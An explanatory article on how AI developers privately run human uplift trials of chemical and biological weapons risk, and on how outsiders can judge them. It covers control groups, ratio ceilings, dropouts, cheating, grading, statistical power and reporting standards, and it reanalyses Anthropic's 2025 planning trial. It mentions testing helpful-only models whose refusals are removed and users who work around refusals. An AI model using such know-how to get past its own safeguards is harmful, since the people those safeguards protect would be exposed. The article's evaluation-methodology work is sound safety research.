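# Human uplift studies run privately by AI developers, and how outsiders can judge them

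## Human uplift studies and what makes one private

A human uplift study measures how much access to an AI model changes people's performance on a task, compared with using other tools such as internet search. Researchers run such studies on programming, legal work and customer service. Companies that develop AI models also run them to find out whether a new model would help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. Nobody can test that directly, so participants work on a substitute task, often writing a plan that experts then grade. The developer typically publishes a page or two about the study and keeps the rest private, so outsiders have to decide how much to trust the study from that short account.

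*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people experienced in running these studies, calls "uplift" a misnomer because access to an AI model does not always improve performance. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards, OpenAI has also used the word for the improvement of one model version over another, which is a different quantity.

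### The basic design

Suppose a company wants to know whether its model helps beginners keep bees. It recruits 60 adults who have never opened a hive and randomly assigns 30 to use the model and 30 to work without it. If people chose their own group, the keener ones might all choose the model, and nobody could separate the effect of their keenness from the effect of the model. Random assignment tends to even out such differences, more reliably in large groups than in small ones.

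The control group gets internet search, and the AI-assisted group gets the same search plus the model. Everyone has two days to write a plan for starting a hive and bringing it through its first winter. Experienced beekeepers then mark each plan out of 100 against a rubric (a fixed marking scheme), without knowing which group it came from. The company compares the two groups' average marks.

Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, 15 were randomized trials in which at least one group had AI access and one did not. The smallest study had fewer than 20 participants, the largest had nearly 5,000, and the median was 110.

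Developers do not always follow this design. Anthropic publishes a system card with each major Claude release, describing the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards (other developers may call this a model card). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners in April, includes an "uplift trial" in which all ten participants had the model, and lists no control group. Expert graders judged how much the model had contributed. Such a trial can show how far people got with the model, but the graders can only estimate how far they would have got without it.

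### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

If the beekeeping control group averages 20 points and the AI-assisted group averages 50, uplift is 30 points as a difference (50 − 20) and 2.5× as a ratio (50 ÷ 20). Suppose the company runs a second study on an easier task, such as reviving houseplants, and the averages are 50 and 90. The difference is then 40 points and the ratio is 1.8×, so the model helps more with houseplants when uplift is measured as a difference but more with beekeeping when it is measured as a ratio.

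Neither measure is wrong, but the ratio is very sensitive to small changes when the control group scores poorly. If the AI-assisted group averages 20, a control average of 5 gives a ratio of 4× and a control average of 4 gives 5×, so a one-point drop in the control average raises the ratio by a quarter. Both measures also have a ceiling, because nobody can score more than 100. A control average of 50, for example, limits the ratio to 2×, however good the model.

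The control group's score limits how much uplift a trial can show. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at a ratio of 5× or a difference of 0.8 (80 points out of 100). The control group in that trial averaged 25%, so even flawless plans from every AI-assisted participant would have produced only 4× and 0.75. The trial could have reached Anthropic's lower threshold of 2.8×, below which the company considered the risk acceptable. Readers can calculate these limits only because Anthropic published the control group's score.

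### Why developers test people and not only models

A benchmark, a fixed set of questions that a model answers alone, costs less than an uplift study. A developer can rerun a benchmark on every new model, whereas an uplift study needs new participants each time. Models now do very well on some benchmarks. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that Claude went from below expert level to comfortably above it within a year on a virology troubleshooting test.

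A high score does not show whether a beginner would know what to ask, would notice a wrong answer, or could have found the same information online. Anthropic argued in the same post that it therefore needed evaluations with real people, and that the right comparison was the internet, the most readily available alternative.

Developers have also made safety promises that depend on how much a model could help people cause harm. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes this principle as an if-then commitment. Anthropic's system cards call its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make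 or obtain and then use known weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. A developer cannot determine whether a model would significantly help a person from a quiz that the model takes alone.

CB-2 concerns novel weapons and expert teams, and Anthropic changed its wording during 2026. In April the test was whether a model could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing to cause harm far beyond that of past catastrophes. Anthropic conceded in the Mythos Preview card that on a very literal reading many models already qualified, since they make such teams more productive in general. Anthropic (2026) dates a revised threshold to 26 May in its log of policy versions. To meet the threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, a model must be able to substitute for scarce human expertise. A well-resourced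 team using the model could do what would require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds worldwide, if only the AI models of 2023 were available.

So when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 placed the model at CB-1 but not CB-2 in September, "not CB-2" meant something different than it had in April.

The model tested in a study often differs slightly from the one customers get. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and refusals would hide what a model could do for someone who found a way around them. Developers therefore often test a helpful-only model, a version without the refusal training. They also save versions of a model, called snapshots, during training. Because trials with people take longer than automated tests, Anthropic ran its uplift trials for Mythos Preview on a helpful-only version of an earlier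 snapshot. It used automated tests to argue that this snapshot matched the released model in the relevant capabilities.

### Five questions behind the word "private"

A study can be private, or "internal", in at least five ways, and each allows a different kind of error.

- Who designed it? The designer picks the task and the comparison, and can pick a task too hard or too easy to show anything.
- Who ran it? Whoever supervises the participants knows whether the control group cheated.
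- Who graded it? A grader who hopes for a particular answer may lean towards it, particularly where the rubric calls for judgment.
- Who paid? Someone who wants the next contract has a reason to please the sponsor.
- Who decides what is published? That person can leave out a detail, an awkward result or the whole study.

A developer can hire outsiders for parts of a study and still decide what to publish. Anthropic reports that it conducted its 2025 trial, contracted participants from two outside companies, SepalAI and Mercor, and had the consulting firm Deloitte grade the plans. Anthropic decided what to publish, and it withheld some thresholds and results from its weapons evaluations as too sensitive. Even so, its competitors had less to show at the time. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a table covering seven developers, lists that trial for Anthropic and "None"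 for the other six, although OpenAI had published a study on an earlier model in 2024.

A developer can outsource nearly all the work on a study and still keep it private. The beekeeping company, for example, could hire a university department to design the study, recruit the participants, run the sessions and grade the plans. The department would make every scientific judgment independently, but its contract would let it publish only with the company's written consent. If the result embarrassed the company, it could refuse consent, and the public might never learn that the study took place.

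That last kind of control matters most to outsiders, and it depends on contracts. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that a contract can secure the researchers' right to publish, though whether they can get such a clause depends on how much they need the developer. Three of the 16 studies covered in those interviews were not intended for publication, for proprietary or security reasons. Only one interviewee came from industry, despite repeated invitations, so the unpublished share of developers' own studies could well be higher.

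A company can pay for a study without controlling it. In 2025 Anthropic said it was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, together with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. Having several sponsors probably makes it harder for any one company to suppress an unwelcome result, though this also depends on the contract.

### What an outsider is judging

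Someone who distrusts a developer's summary may be objecting to the reporting, the study or the conclusion, and it helps to know which. Suppose the beekeeping company publishes every detail of its study, including the fact that half the control group used the model on their phones. The study is spoiled even though the reporting is complete. If the company instead runs a careful study but publishes only one sentence about it, outsiders can't know that the study is sound. If it runs the study well and reports it fully, but concludes that the model cannot help anyone with farming, only the conclusion is unjustified.

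For weapons, it is hard to infer real-world risk from the results of a trial. Researchers have to choose one route to a harmful result to study, and one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on others. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it was not sure how uplift in a trial translates into uplift in the world, and that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model. Ho and Berg (2025) raise this question in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

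An outsider can also accept a conclusion while thinking poorly of the evidence. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2026, outside reviewers agree with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1, a later model than Mythos Preview, probably falls short of CB-2. But they object that the case relies on the subjective judgment of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, with only three on chemical weapons, and they find it "highly concerning" that no third party checked the claim. A developer's conclusion usually rests on several kinds of test, so it can be right even where one of them is weak.

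### Claims of danger and claims of safety

How good a study has to be depends on what the developer uses it for. Anthropic used its 2025 trial to support opposite decisions about two models. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group. This was below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company judged it too close to rule out danger and switched on stronger safeguards, a step it called "precautionary and provisional" (quoted in Ho and Berg). Participants with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high as the control group, which Anthropic counted as evidence that the model did not need those safeguards.

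Underestimating uplift is a bigger problem when a developer concludes that a model doesn't need extra precautions than when it concludes that the model does. Anthropic tested an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 that it called "likely less capable" than the final model, so the released model might have helped people more than the trial showed. (Anthropic planned further testing and did not expect it to change the decision.) Had it tested an earlier snapshot of Opus 4 in the same way, the case for precaution would only have become stronger, since the finished model would have been more worrying still. Unskilled users, too little time and a badly chosen task also usually hide real uplift.

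Small groups can also hide uplift. Suppose the bee model doubles the share of beginners who write a workable plan, from 20% to 40%. With ten people in each group, the AI-assisted group would do no better than the control group in more than one study out of five, just by chance. With a hundred in each group, this would happen in roughly one study out of a thousand. Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight participants in 2024, saw no evidence of uplift, and appropriately said that the pilot was not strong evidence either way.

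If a developer wrongly concludes that a danger is absent, it may release a model without protections it would otherwise have added, and perhaps nobody will notice the mistake until someone misuses the model. The developer also has a commercial interest in finding no danger, which is a reason to require stronger evidence when it controls what the public sees.

False alarms do less harm, but filters that are too broad still turn legitimate researchers away. Much biological knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves both harmful and beneficial work. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* quotes the company's remark that information useful for a weapon could also help to develop a vaccine or a cure. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut the number of biology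 blocks on one of its models by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology. False alarms also tend to be noticed, because the people who are blocked can complain.

Anthropic's safety claim for its recent models is that they don't have CB-2 capabilities. The company already treats them as having CB-1 capabilities and protects them accordingly, and it says it may go into less detail on whether a model has crossed a threshold once the matching safeguards are in place. The CB-2 claim needs the stronger evidence because it asserts that a capability is absent.

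## What a reader must be told, and what developers tell

Readers can learn little from an uplift ratio without knowing how the study produced it. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that model cards often leave even the basics unclear, such as whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or worked on a long planning exercise. Each missing detail could hide a particular error. When a developer claims that a model is safe, the first errors to look for are those that understate uplift.

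Two documents give detailed advice on what to report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. An appendix on uplift studies draws on interviews with people who had run them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains 33 guidelines that borrow from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering.

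### Participants and dropouts

A developer may call its participants "novices" without explaining what they knew. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that evaluators define the term and report how they recruited people, along with the participants' ages, education and experience in chemistry or biology. Researchers can't recruit actual terrorists, so they choose stand-ins and guess which traits matter. Some organisations resort to their own employees, or to people with a security clearance. An AI company's employees may have more technical skill than many would-be attackers, and people with clearances may already know the subject. Such participants have less to gain from the model. If the beekeeping company recruited agriculture graduates, its control group would write decent plans unaided, and the company would learn little about beginners from the trial.

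Colleagues also tend to know each other and may swap tips, which spoils a study of what individuals can do alone. Cost sometimes limits who takes part. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees recruited law students for a study of AI in legal work because practising lawyers were too expensive.

A reader also needs the size of each group at the start and at the end. Suppose 30 people join the beekeeping control group and would average 20 points if they all finished. Ten who would have scored only 5 get frustrated and quit, so the other 20 average 27.5. If nobody leaves the AI-assisted group and it averages 50, the ratio is 1.8× instead of 2.5×. Random assignment made the groups comparable, but after the dropouts they no longer are. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore asks researchers to count how many people they screened, enrolled and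 analysed, to give reasons for every exclusion, and to run the analysis both with and without the people they excluded.

### Tools, and leaks between the groups

Some trials limit the control group to basic internet search, while others allow specialist software or even human experts. According to McCaslin and colleagues, evaluators have tried to keep AI out of the control group by defining the control condition as access to the online resources of 2023. This has become hard because search engines now include AI and much online text is written by AI, so control participants can get AI help without breaking any rule.

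Participants in the control group can also cheat by using a commercial chatbot on their phones after hours, whereas a control group in a drug trial usually has no way to get the drug. Suppose six of the 30 people in the beekeeping control group cheat and score 50, like the AI-assisted group, while the other 24 score 20. The control average rises from 20 to 26, and the measured uplift falls from 30 points to 24. Cheating of this kind nearly always makes a model look less helpful than it is.

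Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested handing out locked-down laptops, blocking websites, keeping the two groups physically apart, and offering an "amnesty" after the study in which people can admit to cheating without penalty. Excluding the people who cheated doesn't fully solve the problem, because they may have been the most resourceful in the group, or the ones struggling the most. The 33 guidelines recommend an intention-to-treat analysis as the main result, which compares people by their assigned group, whatever they actually used. A second analysis can then estimate the effect on those who followed the rules. For a safety claim a reader would want both, because if many people broke the rules, the first will understate what the model can do.

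Participants in laboratory studies may also share equipment. If one person's contaminated workspace ruins another's samples, the results reflect bad luck as well as skill.

Even a clean control group becomes harder to interpret over time. Suppose ordinary search improves until the beekeeping control group averages 40, and a new model lifts the AI-assisted group to 70. The difference is still 30 points and the ratio has dropped from 2.5× to 1.75×, yet beginners with AI now write much better plans. One interviewee compared this to the boiling frog that doesn't notice the water warming. A reader given only the ratio would miss the change, but could see it in the raw averages for both groups.

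### Practice, pay and expectations

People who have never used a chatbot get less out of one. They may not realise, for example, that they can upload a photo of a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. A safety study tries to find out the most a model could do, and untrained participants make the model look weaker. Most of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues interviewed thought that participants in such a study should have experience with AI or receive training.

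Training can also cause the opposite error. If only the AI-assisted group attends a training session, and the instructor works through examples close to the task, that group may learn some of the subject before the study begins. Training both groups avoids most of this problem. Participants can also rely too much on the model and forget that they have the internet.

One interviewee in Paskov and colleagues pointed out that people often confuse two questions: how well people use a model now, which a trial measures, and how well they could use it after a few more years of practice, which the decision to release it depends on. A trial with inexperienced users probably underestimates how well people could use the model after that practice.

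Pay affects how hard participants try. The attackers who worry developers are persistent and highly motivated, whereas a participant on a flat fee may stop at the first plausible draft. McCaslin and colleagues suggest paying participants an hourly rate that suits their skills, plus bonuses for reaching milestones. Bonuses also give the control group a reason to cheat, so a report should describe the payments and the monitoring together.

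Participants also know whether they have the model, so researchers can't blind them as they would in a placebo trial. Those with the model may try harder because they expect to succeed, and those without it may give up. The guidelines recommend logging how long people actively worked and reporting results with and without an adjustment for time. They also recommend giving the control group the same interface with the AI features switched off, so that any benefit from the layout isn't credited to the model. Whether extra effort counts as part of uplift depends on the question being studied, since a capable assistant would presumably also encourage someone planning an attack.

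### The model that participants used

Developers and hosting services update their models, sometimes without telling anyone. An interviewee designing a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that a public model had begun to refuse more requests, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If a model changes halfway through a three-month study, the result reflects a mixture of two models. If it changes for some participants before others, comparisons between participants are no longer valid either. Developers can avoid this in their own studies by using one fixed snapshot of the model throughout, but readers still need to know which snapshot it was.

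Readers also need to know whether the model's safeguards were on, since refusals can hide what it is able to do. Extra tools tend to raise participants' results, as does access to several models at once, because participants can ask one to check another's work. A trial with several models may be closer to what an attacker would do, but a developer can't use it to determine how much its own model contributed.

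### Task and grading

Many of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues interviewed found written tasks "highly dubious" as stand-ins for realistic threats. A good plan doesn't show that its writer has the manual skill to follow it. But in laboratory tasks, researchers have to choose equipment in advance, which rules out other ways of doing the job. Researchers also have to choose between following a whole process in outline and studying one part closely.

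Time limits matter for a similar reason. Two days may be too short for a beginner to learn from the model, get stuck and recover, so a short study can miss uplift that builds over weeks. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that evaluators explain how they chose the task and the measurements, and whether they consulted experts. They make an exception for details that would be dangerous to publish.

Graders can introduce errors. AI-assisted writing tends to be fluent, and a grader may reward the fluency. A grader who recognises the style may also guess which group a plan came from. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends shuffling the plans, removing identifying information and using graders who have no other role in the study. At least two people should mark each plan, or a sample of them, so researchers can calculate how well the graders agree.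 The guidelines give 0.70 as an example of a minimum on one common scale, where 1 means perfect agreement. Inconsistent marking adds noise to both groups' scores, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

### Chance and the 0.005 level

An average from 20 people could easily have been different with another 20, and a confidence interval shows by how much. If the beekeeping company reports an uplift of 30 points with a 95% interval of 21 to 39, any true uplift in that range fits the data reasonably well. The 33 guidelines come with a sentence template for reporting such results. The beekeeping company could fill it in like this: "Among adults who had never opened a hive, access to the model raised the average mark by 30 points (95% interval 21 to 39), compared with internet search alone, over two days." Readers can compare a developer's summary with that sentence to see what the summary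 leaves out.

In many fields, researchers call a result statistically significant if a difference at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when the treatment has no effect (p < 0.05). For new claims about the effects of AI, the guidelines recommend a threshold of 0.5% (p < 0.005), on the grounds that the field is young and false positives would set bad precedents.

For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, moving the significance level from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the number of participants needed by about 70%. Under the guidelines, researchers who have no better estimate should plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much individual scores typically vary). To detect an effect of 0.4, each group needs about 170 people at the stricter level, compared with about 100 at the usual one. For an effect of 0.3, each group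 needs nearly 300 at the stricter level. The median study in Paskov and colleagues' interviews had 110 participants in total. Testing whether the model helps some people more than others takes about four times as many participants as testing whether it helps on average.

At the stricter 0.005 level, a very small trial will usually detect only very large effects. If beekeeping marks have a standard deviation of 15 points and each group has ten people, the trial will usually detect a true difference of 20 points at the 0.05 level, but the difference has to be about 28 points at the 0.005 level.

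The stricter significance level of 0.005 protects against announcing an effect that doesn't exist, which makes sense for a company claiming that its model makes programmers faster. But it also makes missing a real effect more likely, which is the worse mistake in a study of weapons. A developer that wants to report "no significant uplift" would find it easier to do so at 0.005 than at 0.05.

To avoid this problem, the guidelines ask for exact p-values and describe evidence as suggestive, strong or very strong rather than as passing or failing. They also suggest equivalence testing for claims of little or no effect. The researcher names the smallest uplift that would matter and must show that the data rule out an uplift that large. Suppose the beekeeping company considers anything under 10 points harmless, and the trial finds an uplift of 4. With ten people per group, the 95% interval runs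 from about −10 to 18, so the company can't claim that the model is harmless. With a hundred per group, the interval runs from about 0 to 8, which would support the claim. Equivalence testing seems a better standard for a safety claim than either significance level.

### A scored standard for benchmarks only

STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues developed in consultation with 23 experts, has 28 scored criteria. They cover the threat a test relates to, how evaluators built and graded the test, how they got the best performance out of the model, the results, the human comparison, and how the developer interpreted the findings. A report earns one point for each criterion it fully satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies all of them. The score measures only the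 reporting, so a thorough report on a bad test could still earn full marks.

All 28 of STREAM's criteria concern benchmarks. For uplift studies, it offers only advice in an appendix, which McCaslin and colleagues call preliminary and do not score. They also point readers to existing medical standards, such as CONSORT, a checklist for reporting clinical trials.

This gap is odd because an uplift study can strongly influence a developer's decision. McCaslin and colleagues wrote passages from an imaginary model report to show what good reporting looks like. In it, the developer lists five possible findings and will raise its risk rating if three of them occur. One is an uplift of at least 30 percentage points among novices. STREAM would grade how clearly the developer set out this rule, but it has no criteria for grading the study that measures the uplift.

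A year later, in 2026, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* still described STREAM as excluding these trials, and offered its own 33 guidelines as a rubric that reviewers could use instead. The guidelines cover design as well as reporting, and they are demanding. They also depend on one another, so a team that can follow only half of them may get much less than half the benefit. Nobody has yet shown that studies that follow them are better, and the paper calls for expert review and pilot testing before anyone relies on the guidelines for policy decisions.

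### Three system cards compared with STREAM

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations*, checked three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most benchmarks, two of the researchers graded the reporting independently, then all three researchers settled any disagreements. They sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams for comment before finalising them.

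They counted 23 criteria, apparently because some of the 28 are alternatives (a developer explains how either people or a model graded a test). Sixteen of the 23 were at least partly met by one or more of the three reports on some benchmark, and eight of those were fully met. No single report came close to meeting 16 on any one benchmark. For its best-documented benchmark, the Claude report at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria, and the Gemini report met 5 of 19. The o3 report met 11 of 20 on one benchmark and 8 of 22 on another. None of the three gave an example question, a full account of how the developer got the best performance out of the model, or concrete results that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

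Small omissions changed how the results looked. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test, which suggests no progress. But OpenAI had used an easier version, in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's creators ran the harder version that they recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that the model beat them on three of six tests and may have matched them on the other three. (On one test, the experts had taken a harder version than the model.)

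These reports were also among the most detailed available. Reed and colleagues left out some other companies because they had published too little to compare.

The comparison excluded uplift studies because STREAM does. The Claude report included Anthropic's trial with a control group, but the report's grades don't reflect how well Anthropic described that trial. The result is still indirectly relevant to uplift studies. If developers leave out basic details of tests that a computer can rerun overnight, readers have little reason to assume that they report human studies more fully.

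### Human studies in developers' reports

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an early case. Meta recruited 62 internal volunteers, half of them experienced in offensive security. They attempted one hacking challenge with only internet access, then another of similar difficulty with both the internet and the model. Neither the experts nor the novices did significantly better with the model. Practice or tiredness could have affected the second result, because everyone worked without the model first. Employees of a technology company also may not resemble typical attackers. In a separate trial, teams of two spent six hours writing plans for a chemical or biological attack, with or without the model, and Meta again reported no significant uplift.

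A year later such studies were still rare. In its July 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, listed only Anthropic's trial, with groups of eight to ten people. The institute's *FLI AI安全指数* ("AI Safety Index"), a summary of the next edition, from winter 2025, notes as a deterioration that Anthropic's latest round of risk assessment had no human uplift trial.

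The count fell to zero the following summer, when Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that none of the nine companies it covers had conducted human uplift trials for the flagship models the institute selected. One of its reviewers called this "a big threat vector". The finding depends partly on the selection, because for Anthropic the institute chose Claude Opus 4.7 rather than Mythos Preview, for which Anthropic had run its ten-person trial without a control group.

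The table below shows what the Future of Life Institute found in five companies' reports on chemical and biological risk. It relies on the institute's summaries, so it would also omit any study the institute overlooked. The xAI report dates from November 2025, and several of these companies have released newer models since the index came out.

| Developer and model | Human uplift study | Other involvement of people | Developer's conclusion |
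|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | None listed | Nine biology and two chemistry experts probed the model and rated its uplift | Uncertain whether it passes CB-1, so strong safeguards apply; below CB-2 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | None listed | Experts with PhDs (19 for one benchmark, 12 for another) supplied comparison scores | "High" capability, below "Critical" |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Preliminary results from an outside laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories | Experts probed the model and compared its help with what the web offers | Below the company's first threshold for such weapons |
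| Meta, Muse Spark | None listed | None listed | "High risk" without safeguards, moderate or lower with them |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None listed | Human comparison scores on benchmarks | No risk level assigned |

For the other four companies (DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral), the institute found no details of chemical or biological testing at all.

The institute's entry for Google DeepMind mentions a laboratory trial, which seems to contradict the institute's finding that no company ran a trial. The trial probably belongs to an earlier model, since the institute took some of its information from Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind used laboratory trials because written tests measure hands-on skill poorly, and an outside laboratory ran this one. For both reasons, it could be more informative than a written-plan trial that a developer runs itself. But the entry gives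 no sample size, control condition or result, so a reader can't tell how much weight the trial deserves.

The third column of the table contains a good deal of human work, but this work isn't evidence of uplift. OpenAI's experts took the benchmarks so that the company could compare their scores with the model's. Like any benchmark result, that comparison doesn't show whether the model helps a beginner. Anthropic's experts did judge how much the model helped, but again without a control group. Google DeepMind's comparison with the web comes closer to measuring uplift, though experts chose the scenarios and the institute doesn't describe any random assignment.

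The law does little to fill these gaps. According to the institute, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists human uplift studies as one of several example evaluation methods. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. New York and Illinois have similar provisions. A developer could apparently comply without running a human study, or could run one and not report the number of participants.

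### The cost of reporting a study

Publishing a study exposes a developer to criticism. Because Anthropic published its control group's average in 2025, readers could work out that its trial had too low a ceiling. McCaslin and colleagues cite the same trial as a test whose value may be limited if outsiders can't examine its methods. Paskov and colleagues cite Anthropic when they note that published studies often omit key details for safety reasons. These criticisms are fair, but nobody can make them about a company that published no trial, so a reader who only counts known flaws would rank that company higher.

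Anthropic then drew criticism for having no trial in its next round of testing. The absence probably stood out because an earlier round had included one.

A company appears to lose little in the rankings by staying silent about human uplift trials. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first on risk assessment, a grade for which these trials are one of six indicators, although OpenAI had no human uplift trial for the model in question. The institute cited OpenAI's broader set of evaluations and its varied work with outside testers. OpenAI's lead was narrow, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind also received a C+, and none of the nine companies had a trial to set it apart.

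Scoring systems can make this problem worse. STREAM grades each benchmark that a developer reports, so a developer can avoid low marks by leaving out a poorly documented benchmark. A version for uplift studies would have the same weakness unless it also penalised developers for having no study. The institute's 2025 table partly avoided this by printing "None" under six companies' names.

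## What Anthropic's published summaries can and cannot show

Anthropic has published figures from several of its uplift trials, so outsiders can check some of its claims by arithmetic. Two trials give outsiders the most to check. In the planning trial of May 2025, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. In the protocol trial of April 2026, biologists wrote detailed instructions for a laboratory procedure. Each trial's summary takes up a page or two of a system card.

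### The planning trial of 2025

Anthropic tested two models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, in the planning trial and compared both with one control group. Each group had 8 to 10 people, who had up to two days to write a plan. The AI-assisted participants used Claude with its safeguards removed and could turn on its extended thinking mode and research tool. They could also use any other software, but Anthropic gave them no guidance on how to use any of it, which may have made the models look weaker than they were. Anthropic calls the trial "controlled" without saying whether it assigned people to groups at random. It also leaves out the participants' backgrounds and the exact size of each group.

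The control group averaged 25% ± 13%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11% and the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13%. Anthropic reports the ratios as 1.70× and 2.53×. (The rounded averages give 1.68× and 2.52×, so the ratios evidently come from unrounded scores.)

Anthropic doesn't explain the "±" where it reports these scores. The symbol commonly means the standard deviation of individual scores, the standard error, or half the width of a 95% confidence interval. The standard error measures how much a group's average would vary if Anthropic repeated the trial with new people, and in a group of nine it is a third of the standard deviation. Half the width of a 95% confidence interval is about twice the standard error.

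A reader can calculate the uncertainty in the ratio for each possible meaning of "±". If it is the standard deviation and each group had nine people, the standard error is 13 ÷ 3 = 4.3 points in both groups, which is 17.3% of the control group's average and 6.9% of the Opus 4 group's. Squaring these two fractions, adding them and taking the square root gives 0.186, the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.365, and e to the power of 0.365 is 1.44. The 95% interval runs from 2.53 ÷ 1.44 to 2.53 × 1.44, or about 1.8 to 3.6. The same method gives the other intervals in the table.

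| Meaning of "±" | Standard deviation of control scores | Opus 4 ratio, 95% interval | Sonnet 4 ratio, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 13 points | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| Half of a 95% interval | about 20 points | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Standard error | 39 points | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

The figure is unlikely to be a standard error, because the nine scores would then have a standard deviation of 39. For scores between 0 and 100 that average 25, a standard deviation that large requires nearly all of them to be close to 0 or 100. For example, two people could have scored 95 and seven could have scored 5. But then two people with only the internet would have written almost perfect plans, and Anthropic reports that every participant's plan had critical failures.

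For Opus 4, the choice between the other two meanings hardly matters, because both intervals include 2.8×, the level below which Anthropic considered the risk acceptable. The company was right that the trial couldn't rule out danger. For Sonnet 4, if "±" is the standard deviation, the upper end of the interval is 2.5× and the trial supports Anthropic's claim that the uplift was acceptable. If it is half of a 95% interval, the uplift could have been as high as 3.0×, and the trial alone doesn't support the claim. Anthropic could state which meaning it intended in a few words on the card without helping anyone build a weapon.

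A small change in the control group's scores would also have put Opus 4 at 2.8×. It would have reached that level if the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%. In a group of nine, one person scoring about 23 points lower would have been enough.

Both models' ratios use the same control group, so an unusually weak one would have inflated both. Comparing the models directly avoids this problem. The Opus 4 group scored 21 points higher than the Sonnet 4 group, with a 95% interval of 10 to 32 points if "±" is the standard deviation and 4 to 38 if it is half the width of a 95% interval. So Opus 4 very probably helped people more than Sonnet 4, and this conclusion is firmer than either ratio.

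None of these scores shows how close anyone came to a plan that would work. A beekeeping plan could score 90 out of 100 and still fail because it left out buying a queen. Anthropic wrote a few months later that participants with the Claude 4 models had "substantially fewer" critical failures than the control group. It published the counts in a chart but gave no figures in the text.

### A level of concern that nobody could reach

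With the ratio limited to 4×, no model could have reached Anthropic's 5× level of concern. Ho and Berg, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, noticed the problem in June 2025 and asked whether 5× implied a score of 125%. That would make sense if scores could go above 100%, but Anthropic hadn't published the range. Ho and Berg accept that a company may need to withhold some details for safety, but they doubt that the range of possible scores is one of them.

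They also object that Anthropic measures everything against a baseline of 25% without publishing the rubric, so outsiders can't tell what a score of 25% means. The ratio between the groups' scores also depends on what the rubric counts. Suppose 10 of the 100 points went to things that every participant got right, with or without the model. If Deloitte had left those points out, the control group would have averaged 15 points out of 90 and the Opus 4 group 53 out of 90. The ratio would have been 3.5× instead of 2.5×, well above the 2.8× that Anthropic considered acceptable, even though the participants' plans were the same. Without the rubric, readers can't tell how many such points it contained.

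Anthropic also expressed its level of concern as a "raw uplift" of 0.8, again without defining the term. The simplest interpretation is the difference between the two averages, which was 0.38 for Opus 4. Ho and Berg suggest that Anthropic may have divided this difference by the AI-assisted group's score, which gives 0.60. Their formula seems likely to be right because it makes 0.8 equivalent to 5×. If one score is five times another, the difference between them is four-fifths of the larger score. The ceiling is 0.75 under either definition.

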